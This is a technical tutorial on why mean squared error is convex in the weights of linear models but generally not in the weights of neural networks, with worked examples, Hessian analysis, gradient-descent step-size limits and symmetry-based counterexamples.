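# Mean squared error and convexity in neural network training

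## What convexity means, and why squared error has it for a linear model

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct values. Engineers use it to train neural networks, mostly where the answer is a number. MSE is convex as a function of the predictions, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl and any point where the slope is zero is a lowest point. But training can change the predictions only by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the shape of the error as a function of the weights depends on the model. The error is still convex for a linear model, but generally not for a neural network with hidden layers.

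Some notation first. A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output, and θ is the list of its weights, or parameters. The training data are n pairs of an input x_i and a target y_i, the value the model should produce. The residual for an example is output minus target, and

L = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²

Many authors put a factor of one half in front, or leave out the 1/n. Neither choice changes where the minimum is or whether L is convex, but both rescale every curvature of L, so any statement about step sizes has to be adjusted to match.

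Gradient descent is the basic training method. The gradient ∇L collects the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights θ and points in the direction of steepest increase, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) calls this a "stationary point". Critical points come in three kinds. At a local minimum, no nearby weights give a lower loss, and at a local maximum, none give a higher loss. A saddle point has both higher and lower loss arbitrarily close by, like the top of a mountain pass. For example, u² − v² has a saddle point at the origin because it rises along u and falls along v. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere, and a local minimum with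 a higher loss than that is called bad.

Second derivatives can usually distinguish minima, maxima and saddles. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive at a critical point, the point is a local minimum. If any is negative, the point is not a minimum, and a saddle with a negative eigenvalue is called a strict saddle. If some are zero and none is negative, the eigenvalues don't determine whether the point is a minimum. For example, u⁴, −u⁴ and u³ all have zero slope and zero curvature at u = 0, but u⁴ has a minimum there, −u⁴ has a maximum, and u³ has a saddle that is not strict.

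### Two tests for convexity

Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in *Convex Optimization*, the standard textbook, call a function L convex if for any two points u and v, and any t between 0 and 1,

L(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

The left side is the value of the function at a point between u and v. The right side is the height, at that same point, of the chord, which is the straight line joining the graph's points at u and v. So the graph of a convex function never rises above any of its chords. This definition doesn't require derivatives, so it also covers functions with corners, such as |z|. Finding one pair of points where the graph rises above the chord is enough to show that a function isn't convex, but checking a finite number of pairs can't prove that it is.

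The Hessian provides a test for convexity that is useful in proofs. A function with second derivatives is convex exactly when its Hessian is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, at every point. Any smooth function, even a nonconvex one, has a positive semidefinite Hessian at its local minima, so checking the curvature at the end of training doesn't show whether the function is convex. If the eigenvalues are strictly positive everywhere, the function is strictly convex, which means that between any two points on its graph, the graph lies strictly below the chord joining them. The converse is false, as Boyd and Vandenberghe point out, because x⁴ is strictly convex but has zero second derivative at x = 0. Blondel and Roulet state the strict version as an equivalence, which is too strong.

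What convexity buys follows from a third description of it. The tangent plane to a convex function at any point u lies on or below the graph everywhere:

L(v) ≥ L(u) + ∇L(u)·(v − u) for every v

At a critical point u, the gradient term is zero, so L(v) ≥ L(u) for every v. Every critical point of a convex function is therefore a global minimum, which rules out saddle points and local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. Every local minimum is global even where L is not differentiable. Suppose u were a local minimum and some v had lower loss. The chord from u to v would slope downward, and the graph would lie on or below it, so points arbitrarily close to u would have lower loss than u. This contradicts the assumption that u is a local minimum.

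A convex function can have more than one minimum, because its lowest region can be flat. It can also have no minimum, as with e⁻ˣ, which is convex but decreases forever without reaching a lowest value. Convexity doesn't guarantee fast optimization either, and some convex problems are slow to solve in practice.

### Convex in which variable?

Whether a loss is convex depends on which variable it is a function of. Take a model with one weight, f(x) = θx², and a target of 1. The squared error is (θx² − 1)². With x held at 1, it is (θ − 1)², a parabola in θ, which is convex. With θ held at 1, it is (x² − 1)², a W-shaped curve in x with minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them, which is not convex. Training varies θ, so the parabola is the relevant curve. Zhao (2026) similarly distinguishes predictions from weights in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Squared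 loss is convex in the vector of predictions but generally not in the weights, because a network's predictions depend on its weights nonlinearly.

Squared error (f − y)² is convex in the output f because its second derivative with respect to f is always 2. At the point tp + (1 − t)q, with t between 0 and 1, the chord joining the graph at outputs p and q is above the graph by t(1 − t)(p − q)², which is never negative. With a target of 3, for example, the outputs 1 and 4 have squared errors 4 and 1. At their midpoint, 2.5, the chord has height 2.5 and the squared error is 0.25, so the gap is 2.25, which matches the formula. The mean over examples is also convex, because a sum of convex functions with nonnegative coefficients is convex.

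Getting from outputs to weights takes a rule about composition. Suppose the outputs on the training data, stacked into one vector, are an affine function of the weights, meaning a linear function plus a constant: Aθ + c. Let ℓ be any convex function of the outputs. Then ℓ(Aθ + c) is convex in θ. To see why, take two weight settings u and v and mix them in proportions t and 1 − t. Since the proportions add up to 1, the constant c splits the same way, and

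A(tu + (1 − t)v) + c = t(Au + c) + (1 − t)(Av + c)

In words, the outputs at the mixed weights are the same mixture of the outputs at u and at v. Applying the chord inequality for ℓ to those two output vectors gives the chord inequality for the loss in the weights, which completes the proof. The proof requires only that ℓ be convex, so it covers absolute error as well as squared error. It uses affineness only in the displayed equation, which fails for a network with hidden layers.

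Failing to prove that a loss is convex does not show that it is non-convex. CVX's *The DCP ruleset*, part of the manual for a convex optimisation package, states that the package's composition rules are sufficient but not necessary. The package rejects the entropy function, −Σ x log x, when a user writes it as a sum of products, even though the function is concave (its negative is convex) and so acceptable in principle. To show that a loss is not convex, one needs a chord that falls below the graph at some point, or a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

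For a linear model and MSE the Hessian comes out explicitly. Let X be the matrix with one row per example and one column per weight, so that the outputs are Xθ. Then

L = (1/n)‖Xθ − y‖²
∇L = (2/n)Xᵀ(Xθ − y)
Hessian = (2/n)XᵀX

For any direction v in weight space, the curvature vᵀ(2/n)XᵀXv equals (2/n)‖Xv‖², a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The Hessian contains neither θ nor y, so the curvature in a given direction is the same at every θ, and the targets affect only the location and value of the minimum. As a function of the outputs, MSE has curvature 2/n in every direction, so any differences in curvature between directions in weight space come from X. A minimum always exists, which is not true of every convex quadratic. Boyd and Vandenberghe list three cases for quadratics, with one minimiser, many or none. A convex quadratic has no minimiser only if it falls without bound, which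 MSE cannot do because an average of squares is never negative.

### A line through three points

Take the model f(x) = wx + b and the data (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The rows of X are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), so XᵀX = [[5, 3], [3, 3]], and multiplying by 2/3 gives

Hessian = [[10/3, 2], [2, 2]]

The Hessian's eigenvalues are (8 ± 2√10)/3, or about 4.77 and 0.56. Both are positive, so the loss is strictly convex and has one minimum. Setting the gradient to zero gives 5w + 3b = 11 and 3w + 3b = 8, so w = 1.5 and b = 7/6 ≈ 1.17. The residuals there are 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, and the MSE is 1/18 ≈ 0.056, the lowest any line can achieve on these three points.

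The loss curves most along the direction of roughly (0.81, 0.59) in (w, b), where the slope and intercept increase together and raise every output. It curves least along the direction where one increases as the other decreases. Moving that way tilts the line around a point near x = 1.4, in the middle of the data, so the outputs and the loss change little.

Gradient descent could solve this problem too, and because the loss is quadratic one can follow it exactly. Write e for the difference between the current weights and the minimum, and H for the Hessian. The gradient is He, so one step turns e into (I − ηH)e. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ this is just multiplication by 1 − ηλ. The Distill article *Why Momentum Really Works* builds its whole analysis on this fact: the error splits into independent pieces, one per eigenvector, and each piece shrinks or grows at its own fixed rate.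 A piece shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if 0 < ηλ < 2. All of them must shrink, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

η < 2 / (largest eigenvalue)

For the line, this limit is 2/4.77 ≈ 0.42. At w = b = 0, the MSE is 8.67 and the gradient is (−7.33, −5.33). From there, a step with η = 0.1 leads to w ≈ 0.73, b ≈ 0.53 and an MSE of 2.41. With η = 0.5, the first step overshoots the minimum and raises the MSE to 16.6, and the second overshoots in the other direction and raises it to 32.0. Training diverges at this step size even though the problem is convex.

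Some authors include a factor of one half in the loss, which halves the Hessian's eigenvalues and doubles the limit on the learning rate. Zhao and *Why Momentum Really Works* both use the half but don't average over the examples, so their Hessian is XᵀX. For this line, its largest eigenvalue is 7.16 and the limit is 0.28. Gradient descent takes the same steps under either convention once the learning rate is rescaled to match.

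### What sets the speed

When the learning rate η is below the limit, gradient descent converges only as fast as the slowest-shrinking component of the error. That component corresponds either to the smallest eigenvalue, where the steps are small, or to the largest, where they overshoot the minimum and come back. Convergence is fastest at η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where both components shrink at the same rate. For the line, this value is exactly 0.375.

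| Learning rate | Error factor per step, steep direction | Error factor per step, shallow direction | Steps until both errors shrink 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 81 |
| 0.375 | −0.79 | 0.79 | 20 |
| 0.4 | −0.91 | 0.78 | 49 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 0.72 | never |

At the best learning rate, the factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Here κ ≈ 8.55. Gradient descent would finish in a single step if κ were 1, but with κ = 1,000 the factor is 0.998, and the same hundredfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

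The condition number depends on how the inputs are represented, and changing the representation can greatly improve it. For example, subtracting the mean input, 1, from every x makes the Hessian diagonal, with entries 4/3 and 2. The model can still fit the same lines, and the lowest MSE is still 0.056, but the condition number is now 1.5 and the best factor is 0.2. Three steps now make as much progress as twenty did before.

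Momentum is a variant of gradient descent that carries a fraction m of each step into the next. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives a wider stable range, 0 < ηλ < 2 + 2m, and a best factor that has √κ in place of κ. For the line in its original form, the best factor is about 0.49 per step in the long run instead of 0.79.

Convex losses that are not quadratic have no such exact solution, but some guarantees still hold. If all curvatures lie between α > 0 and B everywhere, Zhao proves that gradient descent with η = 1/B multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − α/B at each step. For the three-point line, this bound is 0.88, while the true worst case is 0.78. If curvature can fall to zero, the bound no longer guarantees progress. According to Blondel and Roulet, gradient descent on a smooth convex function still converges to a minimum, but at a sublinear rate, meaning that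 no fixed percentage improvement per step holds from start to finish. In real networks, curvature changes as the weights move, so a limit computed at one moment may not hold later.

### Flat directions and the ridge penalty

Suppose the model receives the same input twice, by mistake or because two columns of a dataset carry the same information in the same units. The model is then f(x) = w₁x + w₂x + b. The weights w₁ and w₂ affect the outputs only through their sum, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the outputs. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are 8, 2/3 and 0. The loss is still convex, but it reaches its minimum at every point on the line where w₁ + w₂ = 1.5 and b = 7/6.

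Gradient descent never moves along the flat direction because the gradient has no component there, so where it ends depends on where it starts. From w₁ = w₂ = 0, it arrives at 0.75 and 0.75. From w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, it preserves the difference of 2 and arrives at 1.75 and −0.25. Both settings have an MSE of 0.056. The duplicate also raises the largest curvature from 4.77 to 8, which lowers the stability limit from 0.42 to 0.25.

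Flat directions appear whenever the columns of X are linearly dependent, and exact duplicates are only the simplest case. The columns must be dependent if the model has more weights than there are examples. All the minimisers give the same outputs on the training data, because MSE is strictly convex in the outputs and has only one best output vector. Their predictions can differ on new inputs. With the duplicated input, this happens when the two columns are no longer identical. For an example with 1 in one column and 2 in the other, the predictions of the two solutions above differ by 1.

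The usual remedy is to add a ridge penalty, ρ‖θ‖², to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of squared weights. The penalty's Hessian is 2ρ times the identity matrix, so it raises every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian by 2ρ. The zero eigenvalue becomes positive, which makes the loss strictly convex and leaves exactly one minimiser. With ρ = 0.1 in the duplicated problem, the eigenvalues are 8.2, 0.87 and 0.2, and the unique solution is w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.77 with b ≈ 1.03. Its MSE is 0.067, slightly worse than 0.056, because the penalty pulls the weights away from the best fit. The condition number is 41, so a small penalty mainly makes the solution unique and does not ensure fast convergence.

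*Why Momentum Really Works* explains that stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. When the weights start at zero, the components of the solution with large eigenvalues converge first. The components with small eigenvalues, which are the most sensitive to noise in the targets, are still close to zero when training stops.

### "Linear" means linear in the weights

The composition rule applies whenever the outputs are affine in the weights, with the inputs held at their observed values, so the model can be curved in x. For example, the loss for the polynomial a + bx + cx² is still convex in a, b and c, because x² is just another column of known numbers in X. On the three data points, 1 + 2.5x − 0.5x² gives an MSE of zero.

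Gradient descent, however, converges slowly on this problem. The curvatures are now about 15.65, 0.94 and 0.08, which gives a condition number of roughly 194. The learning rate must stay below 0.13, and at the best rate, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 450 steps, compared with 20 for the line. Solving the linear equations ∇L = 0 directly avoids these steps and is the obvious choice for a small problem.

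The same reasoning reaches some neural networks. A network's last layer typically computes a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers produce from the input. Freeze the earlier layers, often called the backbone, and the features become fixed columns of X. The outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, and training those weights alone on MSE is least squares. Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, write out the solution with a ridge penalty. Stack the features of the n examples as the columns of a matrix Φ and the targets as the columns of Y. The best last-layer weights are then

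W = YΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + βI)⁻¹

They sum the squared errors, whereas MSE averages them, so their β corresponds to nρ here. The matrix to invert has one row per feature, regardless of how many examples there are.

This works even if the backbone is untrained. Randomised neural networks have fixed random hidden weights, and only their output weights are fitted. Galashov and colleagues describe such networks as a degenerate case of their own method. The loss is convex in the output weights, but the network cannot adapt its features to the task. If no weighted sum of the random features comes close to the target function, no amount of optimisation will help.

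Galashov and colleagues train the backbone as well, alternating between solving for the last layer and taking a gradient step on the backbone. Training usually processes the data in small batches, and a last layer that is optimal for one batch overfits to it, so its weights change sharply from batch to batch. They therefore replace the ordinary ridge penalty with a penalty on the distance from the previous last-layer weights. Each solve remains a strictly convex problem with a closed-form solution.

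The backbone's remaining training problem is not convex, and the backbone's own layers are not the only reason. Galashov and colleagues prove that once the last layer is always at its optimum, the loss is non-convex even as a function of the features themselves, treated as free variables, unless all targets are zero. If every feature changes sign, the optimal last layer changes sign too, so the outputs and the loss stay the same. The midpoint between a useful set of features and its negative is all zeros, from which the model can predict only zero. The loss is higher there than at either end, so the graph rises above its chord. With a ridge penalty, the all-zero features are also a critical point, so gradient descent on the features that starts there would stay there, although better features exist in almost any direction.

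## Testing a network for convexity

The convexity proof for linear models fails for networks with a hidden layer, but their loss could still be convex. Two tests can determine whether it is. The midpoint test compares the loss at three weight settings and needs no calculus, so it makes sense to try it first. The second-derivative test takes more work, but it also shows where the loss bends downward and which part of the formula causes this.

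### The midpoint test

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output. The first weight, a, multiplies the input, and the second weight, b, multiplies the result, so the output is abx. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the MSE is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)²

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this function as the simplest example of a linear network, one whose layers have no activation functions. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1. The chord between the two solutions has height 0 throughout, and the graph rises above it at the midpoint, so L is not convex.

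Other pairs of points can fail to show that the loss is non-convex. Between (1, 1) and (1, 3), the loss is 0 and 4 at the ends and 1 at the midpoint, which is below the chord's height of 2. A more reliable method than picking pairs at random is to start from one good solution and get the second point by applying a symmetry, meaning a change of weights that leaves every output the same. Both ends then have the same low loss, so the loss is non-convex if it is higher at the midpoint.

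The toy network's sign-flip symmetry also holds for networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of the last hidden layer, along with that layer's biases, leaves every output unchanged. At the midpoint between the original and flipped parameters, those weights and biases are all zero, so the network predicts the same constant for every input. The MSE of a tanh network is therefore non-convex whenever the network can fit the data better than any constant.

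### Exchanging hidden units

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the sums that the next layer computes. A layer of m units has m! orderings, and *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) defines the corresponding set of equivalent weights for deep networks, where each hidden layer can be reordered separately.

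A network with two ReLU units has output relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x), where relu(z) = max(0, z). The training inputs are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both fit the data exactly, with an MSE of 0. In each case, one unit handles x = 1 and the other handles x = −1. At the midpoint of these weights, (0, 0), both outputs are 0 and the MSE is 1, so the loss isn't convex.

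The argument needs one condition: averaging the exchanged solutions must give a worse network. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) contains a loss for which it doesn't:

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²)

Exchanging w₁ and w₂ leaves this loss unchanged, but the loss is still convex for every γ ≥ 0 because its Hessian has eigenvalues 4 + 2γ and 2γ. When γ = 0, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint all have zero loss. This is the linear model with a duplicated input again, and its minima form a line.

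The loss of a network with one hidden layer is non-convex if m hidden units can fit the training data better than one unit can. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights over all m! orderings of a solution's hidden units could not raise it. That average gives every unit the same weights, so the m units act as a single unit with a larger outgoing weight, and one unit would fit the data as well as m units do. In the ReLU example, two identical units always output 0 for at least one of the two inputs, so their MSE is at least 0.5, while two different units can reach an MSE of 0.

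Many explanations of why a neural network's loss function is non-convex identify two minima without showing that the loss rises between them. When a user called avocado asked about this on Cross Validated, a question-and-answer site for statistics, one popular answer argued that the function can't be convex because exchanging units produces a second minimum. A later comment points out that only strictly convex functions must have a unique minimum, so a second minimum alone doesn't rule out convexity.

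A function with more than one isolated global minimum is not convex, because the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) use this argument in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. They study a teacher–student setting, where a known network (the teacher) produces the targets and another network (the student) learns to match it. Both networks are sums of k ReLU units, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The student then has k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the teacher's units. With two units, the MSE is zero at both minima but 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18, halfway between them.

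Testing a trained network takes little compute, because it only requires shuffling the hidden units, averaging the shuffled weights with the originals, and evaluating the training loss once. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) write in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the line between two permuted copies of a trained network tends to cross a high barrier. They define the barrier as the largest gap between the loss and the chord, which is usually at the midpoint, and measure it for cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) and for classification error.

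Some researchers have gone further and argued that these permutations are the only source of non-convexity. If so, the barriers between independently trained networks would disappear once their units were put in matching order. Sharma and colleagues find that existing evidence supports only a weak version of this claim, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. The strong version requires a single reordering of each network that works for every pair. Their own evidence for it is that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Even the strong version would describe only the region between trained solutions. As a claim about the whole loss it is false, since (1 − ab)² is non-convex even though it has only one hidden unit and so nothing to permute.

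### Rescaling a ReLU unit

ReLU units have a second symmetry, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls positive scaling. For any α > 0, relu(αz) = α·relu(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

This symmetry gives a more general proof than exchanging units does. Take a unit in the last hidden layer with incoming weights w (including the bias) and outgoing weight a. The settings (αw, a/α) and (w/α, αa) both give the original outputs. Their midpoint is (cw, ca), where c = (α + 1/α)/2, so the unit contributes c² times its original amount to the output. This factor is about 1.56 for α = 2 and about 25.5 for α = 10. As α grows, the loss at the midpoint grows without limit while the loss at both ends stays the same.

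The MSE of a ReLU network is therefore non-convex whenever training adjusts both layers and some hidden unit can affect at least one training output. The proof works for any targets, even if the network fits them poorly. In the toy network with α = 10, the endpoints (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, while their midpoint has a loss of about 600.

### The second-derivative test

Write r_i for the residual of example i. Differentiating L once with respect to the weights gives

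∇L = (2/n) Σ r_i ∇f(x_i)

Each term is a product of two quantities that depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms:

Hessian = (2/n)(JᵀJ + Σ r_i ∇²f(x_i))

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with one row per example and one column per weight. ∇²f(x_i) is the Hessian of the output for example i. For a linear model, J is X and the second derivatives of the outputs are zero, so the formula reduces to (2/n)XᵀX.

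The first term, (2/n)JᵀJ, is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Like (2/n)XᵀX, it can't have negative curvature in any direction. It reflects the convexity of squared error in the outputs, since the factor 2 is the second derivative of squared error with respect to the output. The second term multiplies each output's curvature by its residual. Both can be positive or negative, so the convexity of squared error doesn't restrict the sign of this term.

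Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the same decomposition for half the sum of squared errors, so their formula has no factor of 2/n. They also point out that the decomposition depends on which computations count as part of the loss function. If the whole network does, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the full Hessian, and the guarantee no longer applies because the larger loss function isn't convex in its argument.

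For the toy network, the output is ab, the residual is ab − 1 and the Jacobian is (b, a). The only nonzero second derivative of the output is the mixed one, which equals 1. So

Hessian = 2[[b², ab], [ab, a²]] + 2(ab − 1)[[0, 1], [1, 0]]

When a = b, both terms have eigenvectors along (1, 1), where the weights change together, and (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. The table gives the curvature in these two directions, in that order.

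| Weights (a, b) | Residual | Gauss–Newton term | Residual term | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | −2, 2 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | −0.19 | 3.24, 0 | −0.38, 0.38 | 2.86, 0.38 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.21 | 4.84, 0 | 0.42, −0.42 | 5.26, −0.42 |

At (0, 0) the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues have opposite signs, so the point is a strict saddle. The Gauss–Newton term is zero there. A function can be non-convex without all its second derivatives being negative.

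The test is also useful at the origin for larger networks. If a network has one hidden layer of tanh or linear units and no biases, its Jacobian is zero when all its weights are zero. The only second derivatives of the loss that can be nonzero there pair a unit's incoming weights with its outgoing weight. These entries of the Hessian are −(2/n) Σ y_i x_i, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue unless the sum is zero. For the toy network, this formula gives the −2 in the table.

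The Gauss–Newton matrix can't replace the Hessian in this test, although several popular optimisers use approximations to it. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) note in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that the matrix can't represent negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs. In that case, its eigenvalues are never negative, whatever the network.

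ReLU doesn't remove the residual term either. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of its corner, but a weight in one layer still multiplies a weight in the next. For a·relu(w) with w > 0, the output is aw, as in the toy example. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh explain that straight-line activations can remove the residual term from second derivatives with respect to the hidden units' values, but not from those with respect to the weights.

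Computing the full Hessian is impractical except for small networks. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights, the Hessian has roughly 10¹⁴ entries. Standard software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen direction v without building the matrix, in time proportional to that of running the network. If vᵀHv is negative for even one v, the loss isn't convex.

A ridge penalty makes a linear model's loss strictly convex, but it doesn't do so for this network. The penalty ρ(a² + b²) raises both eigenvalues by 2ρ. At a = b = t, the curvature along (1, −1) becomes 2(1 + ρ − t²), which is negative when t² exceeds 1 + ρ. A larger penalty moves this region of negative curvature further out but never eliminates it.

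### Close to a minimum

The negative curvature at (1.1, 1.1) is close to a minimum, and there is some arbitrarily close to every minimum. The determinant of the toy's Hessian is

4(1 − ab)(3ab − 1)

The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues, so when it is negative, one of them is negative. This happens when ab is greater than 1 or less than 1/3. Every minimum has ab = 1, so every neighbourhood of a minimum includes points where ab is slightly greater than 1. The loss is therefore not convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum.

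The shape of the set of minima also shows that the loss isn't convex. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, but here they form the two branches of the curve ab = 1, and a straight line between two points on the same branch leaves the curve. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, extend this reasoning to overparameterised networks, which have more weights than outputs to fit. The weights that fit the data exactly typically form a continuous surface. For a nonlinear model this surface is generally curved, and the loss can't be convex around a curved part of it. For an overparameterised linear model the surface is flat, so this argument doesn't rule out convexity.

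They also give an argument from the Hessian. With one training example, the Gauss–Newton term has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. The residual is positive on one side of the solutions and negative on the other, so the residual term changes sign. If the output's Hessian has at least two nonzero eigenvalues, the Gauss–Newton term can't offset the residual term's negative curvature on both sides. The toy meets this condition exactly. Their general proposition, for n examples, requires more than 2n nonzero eigenvalues for at least one output, so it doesn't cover the toy.

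Networks with fewer weights than outputs to fit, by contrast, typically have isolated minima with positive curvature in every direction, so the loss is convex in a small region around each. The same contrast appears in the teacher–student setting, where "overparameterised" means that the student has more units than the teacher. Safran and colleagues prove that when the two have equal numbers of units, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at a global minimum is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. If the student has even one extra unit, points with negative curvature lie arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which the loss is differentiable.

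In that case, the output weights are fixed at 1, so there is no rescaling to curve the set of minima. The extra student unit and another can together reproduce a teacher unit with weights v if their weights are αv and (1 − α)v, for any α between 0 and 1. These minima lie on a straight line, yet the loss around it still isn't convex. So a flat set of minima doesn't guarantee local convexity, although a curved one rules it out.

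The Hessian at the minimum itself shows none of this. When the network fits the data exactly, every residual is zero and only the Gauss–Newton term remains. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, shows that the Hessian at such a minimum has as many positive eigenvalues as there are data points, and that the rest are zero. The toy example has two weights and one data point, and its eigenvalues at (1, 1) are 4 and 0. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, add that the residual term is negligible once the residuals are small. The second-derivative test is therefore best applied early in training, when the residuals are still large.

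Two points can also pass the midpoint test after training, even though the loss as a whole is non-convex, if both lie in a convex region where the network's outputs on the dataset stay constant or nearly so. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, construct large regions of this kind around trained weights. The simplest kind comes from adding to a layer's weights a matrix that gives zero when multiplied by every feature vector the layer receives. This leaves the outputs on that dataset unchanged, however large the addition. In a ReLU network with layers 64 units wide, one could typically move about 300 times as far along the directions they found as along generic directions. Rescaling generally doesn't produce such regions, because it moves the weights along a curve.

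### Convexity in one layer at a time

The toy loss is convex in a and b separately, but not in both together. With b fixed, (1 − ab)² is a parabola in a with curvature 2b², and with a fixed it is a parabola in b with curvature 2a². These curvatures are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, and they are never negative. Two points with the same a or the same b therefore always pass the midpoint test.

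The mean squared error of a linear network of any depth is convex in each layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed. The outputs are then linear in that layer's weights, so the composition rule applies. Rister and Rubin (2016), in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, call a function with this property multi-convex.

This suggests training one layer at a time and solving a convex problem at each step. In the toy example, fixing b = 2 and solving for a gives a = 0.5 and zero loss immediately. Starting from (0, 0), the method cannot lower the loss, because the loss is 1 for every a when b = 0 and for every b when a = 0. Rister and Rubin call such a point a partial minimum, meaning that no change to a single layer lowers the loss, though a change to several layers at once might. Here, increasing both weights together lowers it. Every local minimum of a multi-convex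 function is a partial minimum, but a partial minimum need not be a local minimum, as (0, 0) shows.

In a ReLU network, the weight space of a single layer divides into convex pieces, and the loss is convex on each piece but not necessarily across them. As the layer's weights change, some hidden units switch on or off for some examples. Within a piece, no unit switches, so the outputs are affine in the layer's weights and the loss is convex. If the last layer has no activation function after it, the loss is convex over that layer's entire weight space, as the frozen-backbone case showed.

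The network relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x) shows that a loss can be convex on each piece without being convex overall. Where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the MSE on the two examples is ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²], which reaches 0 at (1, −1). Where both weights are positive, both units output 0 at x = −1, and the MSE is ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 1], which never falls below 0.5.

Networks therefore have two sources of non-convexity. The loss (1 − ab)² involves no activation function and is non-convex because it multiplies weights from different layers. The network relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x) has only one layer of trainable weights, and its loss is non-convex because of the corner in the activation. An ordinary ReLU network has both sources. While no unit switches on or off, it behaves like a linear network, so its loss is convex in each layer's weights separately but generally still not in all the weights together.

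Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how much of the nonlinearity in a network's outputs comes from the activation functions and how much from products of weights across layers. They compared the true network with a "frozen" one, in which each activation function is replaced by its tangent line at the current weights. The frozen outputs are affine in each layer's weights separately, so any remaining nonlinearity comes from products across layers. The difference between the two networks comes from the activation functions. The test networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and were trained with MSE on images of handwritten digits. For small random changes to all the weights, products across layers accounted for most of the nonlinearity throughout training. This suggests that removing the activation functions would leave much of the nonlinearity in place, though it doesn't measure non-convexity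 directly.

### Common errors

Linear activation functions and squared loss do not guarantee a convex problem, contrary to a comment under avocado's question. The toy network is a counterexample. The mistake is natural because a linear network, like a linear model, can compute only linear functions of its input. The toy network's loss, (1 − c)², is convex in the product c = ab, but training adjusts a and b, and the loss is not jointly convex in those.

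A non-convex loss need not have bad local minima. The gradient of the toy loss (ab − 1)² is 2(ab − 1)(b, a), which is zero only when ab = 1 or when both weights are zero. The first case gives a loss of 0, and the second is a saddle point. Every local minimum is therefore global, as Sun and colleagues note, and deeper linear networks share this property under mild conditions. Copies of a solution made by exchanging or rescaling units have the same loss as the original, so they are no worse.

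Avocado also asked whether the loss would be convex if units could not be exchanged, and it would not. In the two-unit ReLU example, requiring w₁ ≥ w₂ excludes the duplicate solutions. The weights (1, −1), with a loss of 0, and (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.5, both meet this requirement. A convex loss would be at most 0.25 at their midpoint, (0.75, −0.25), but the loss there is 0.3125. The point (0.5, 0.5) is also a local minimum but not a global one, so minima that are not copies of one another can have different losses.

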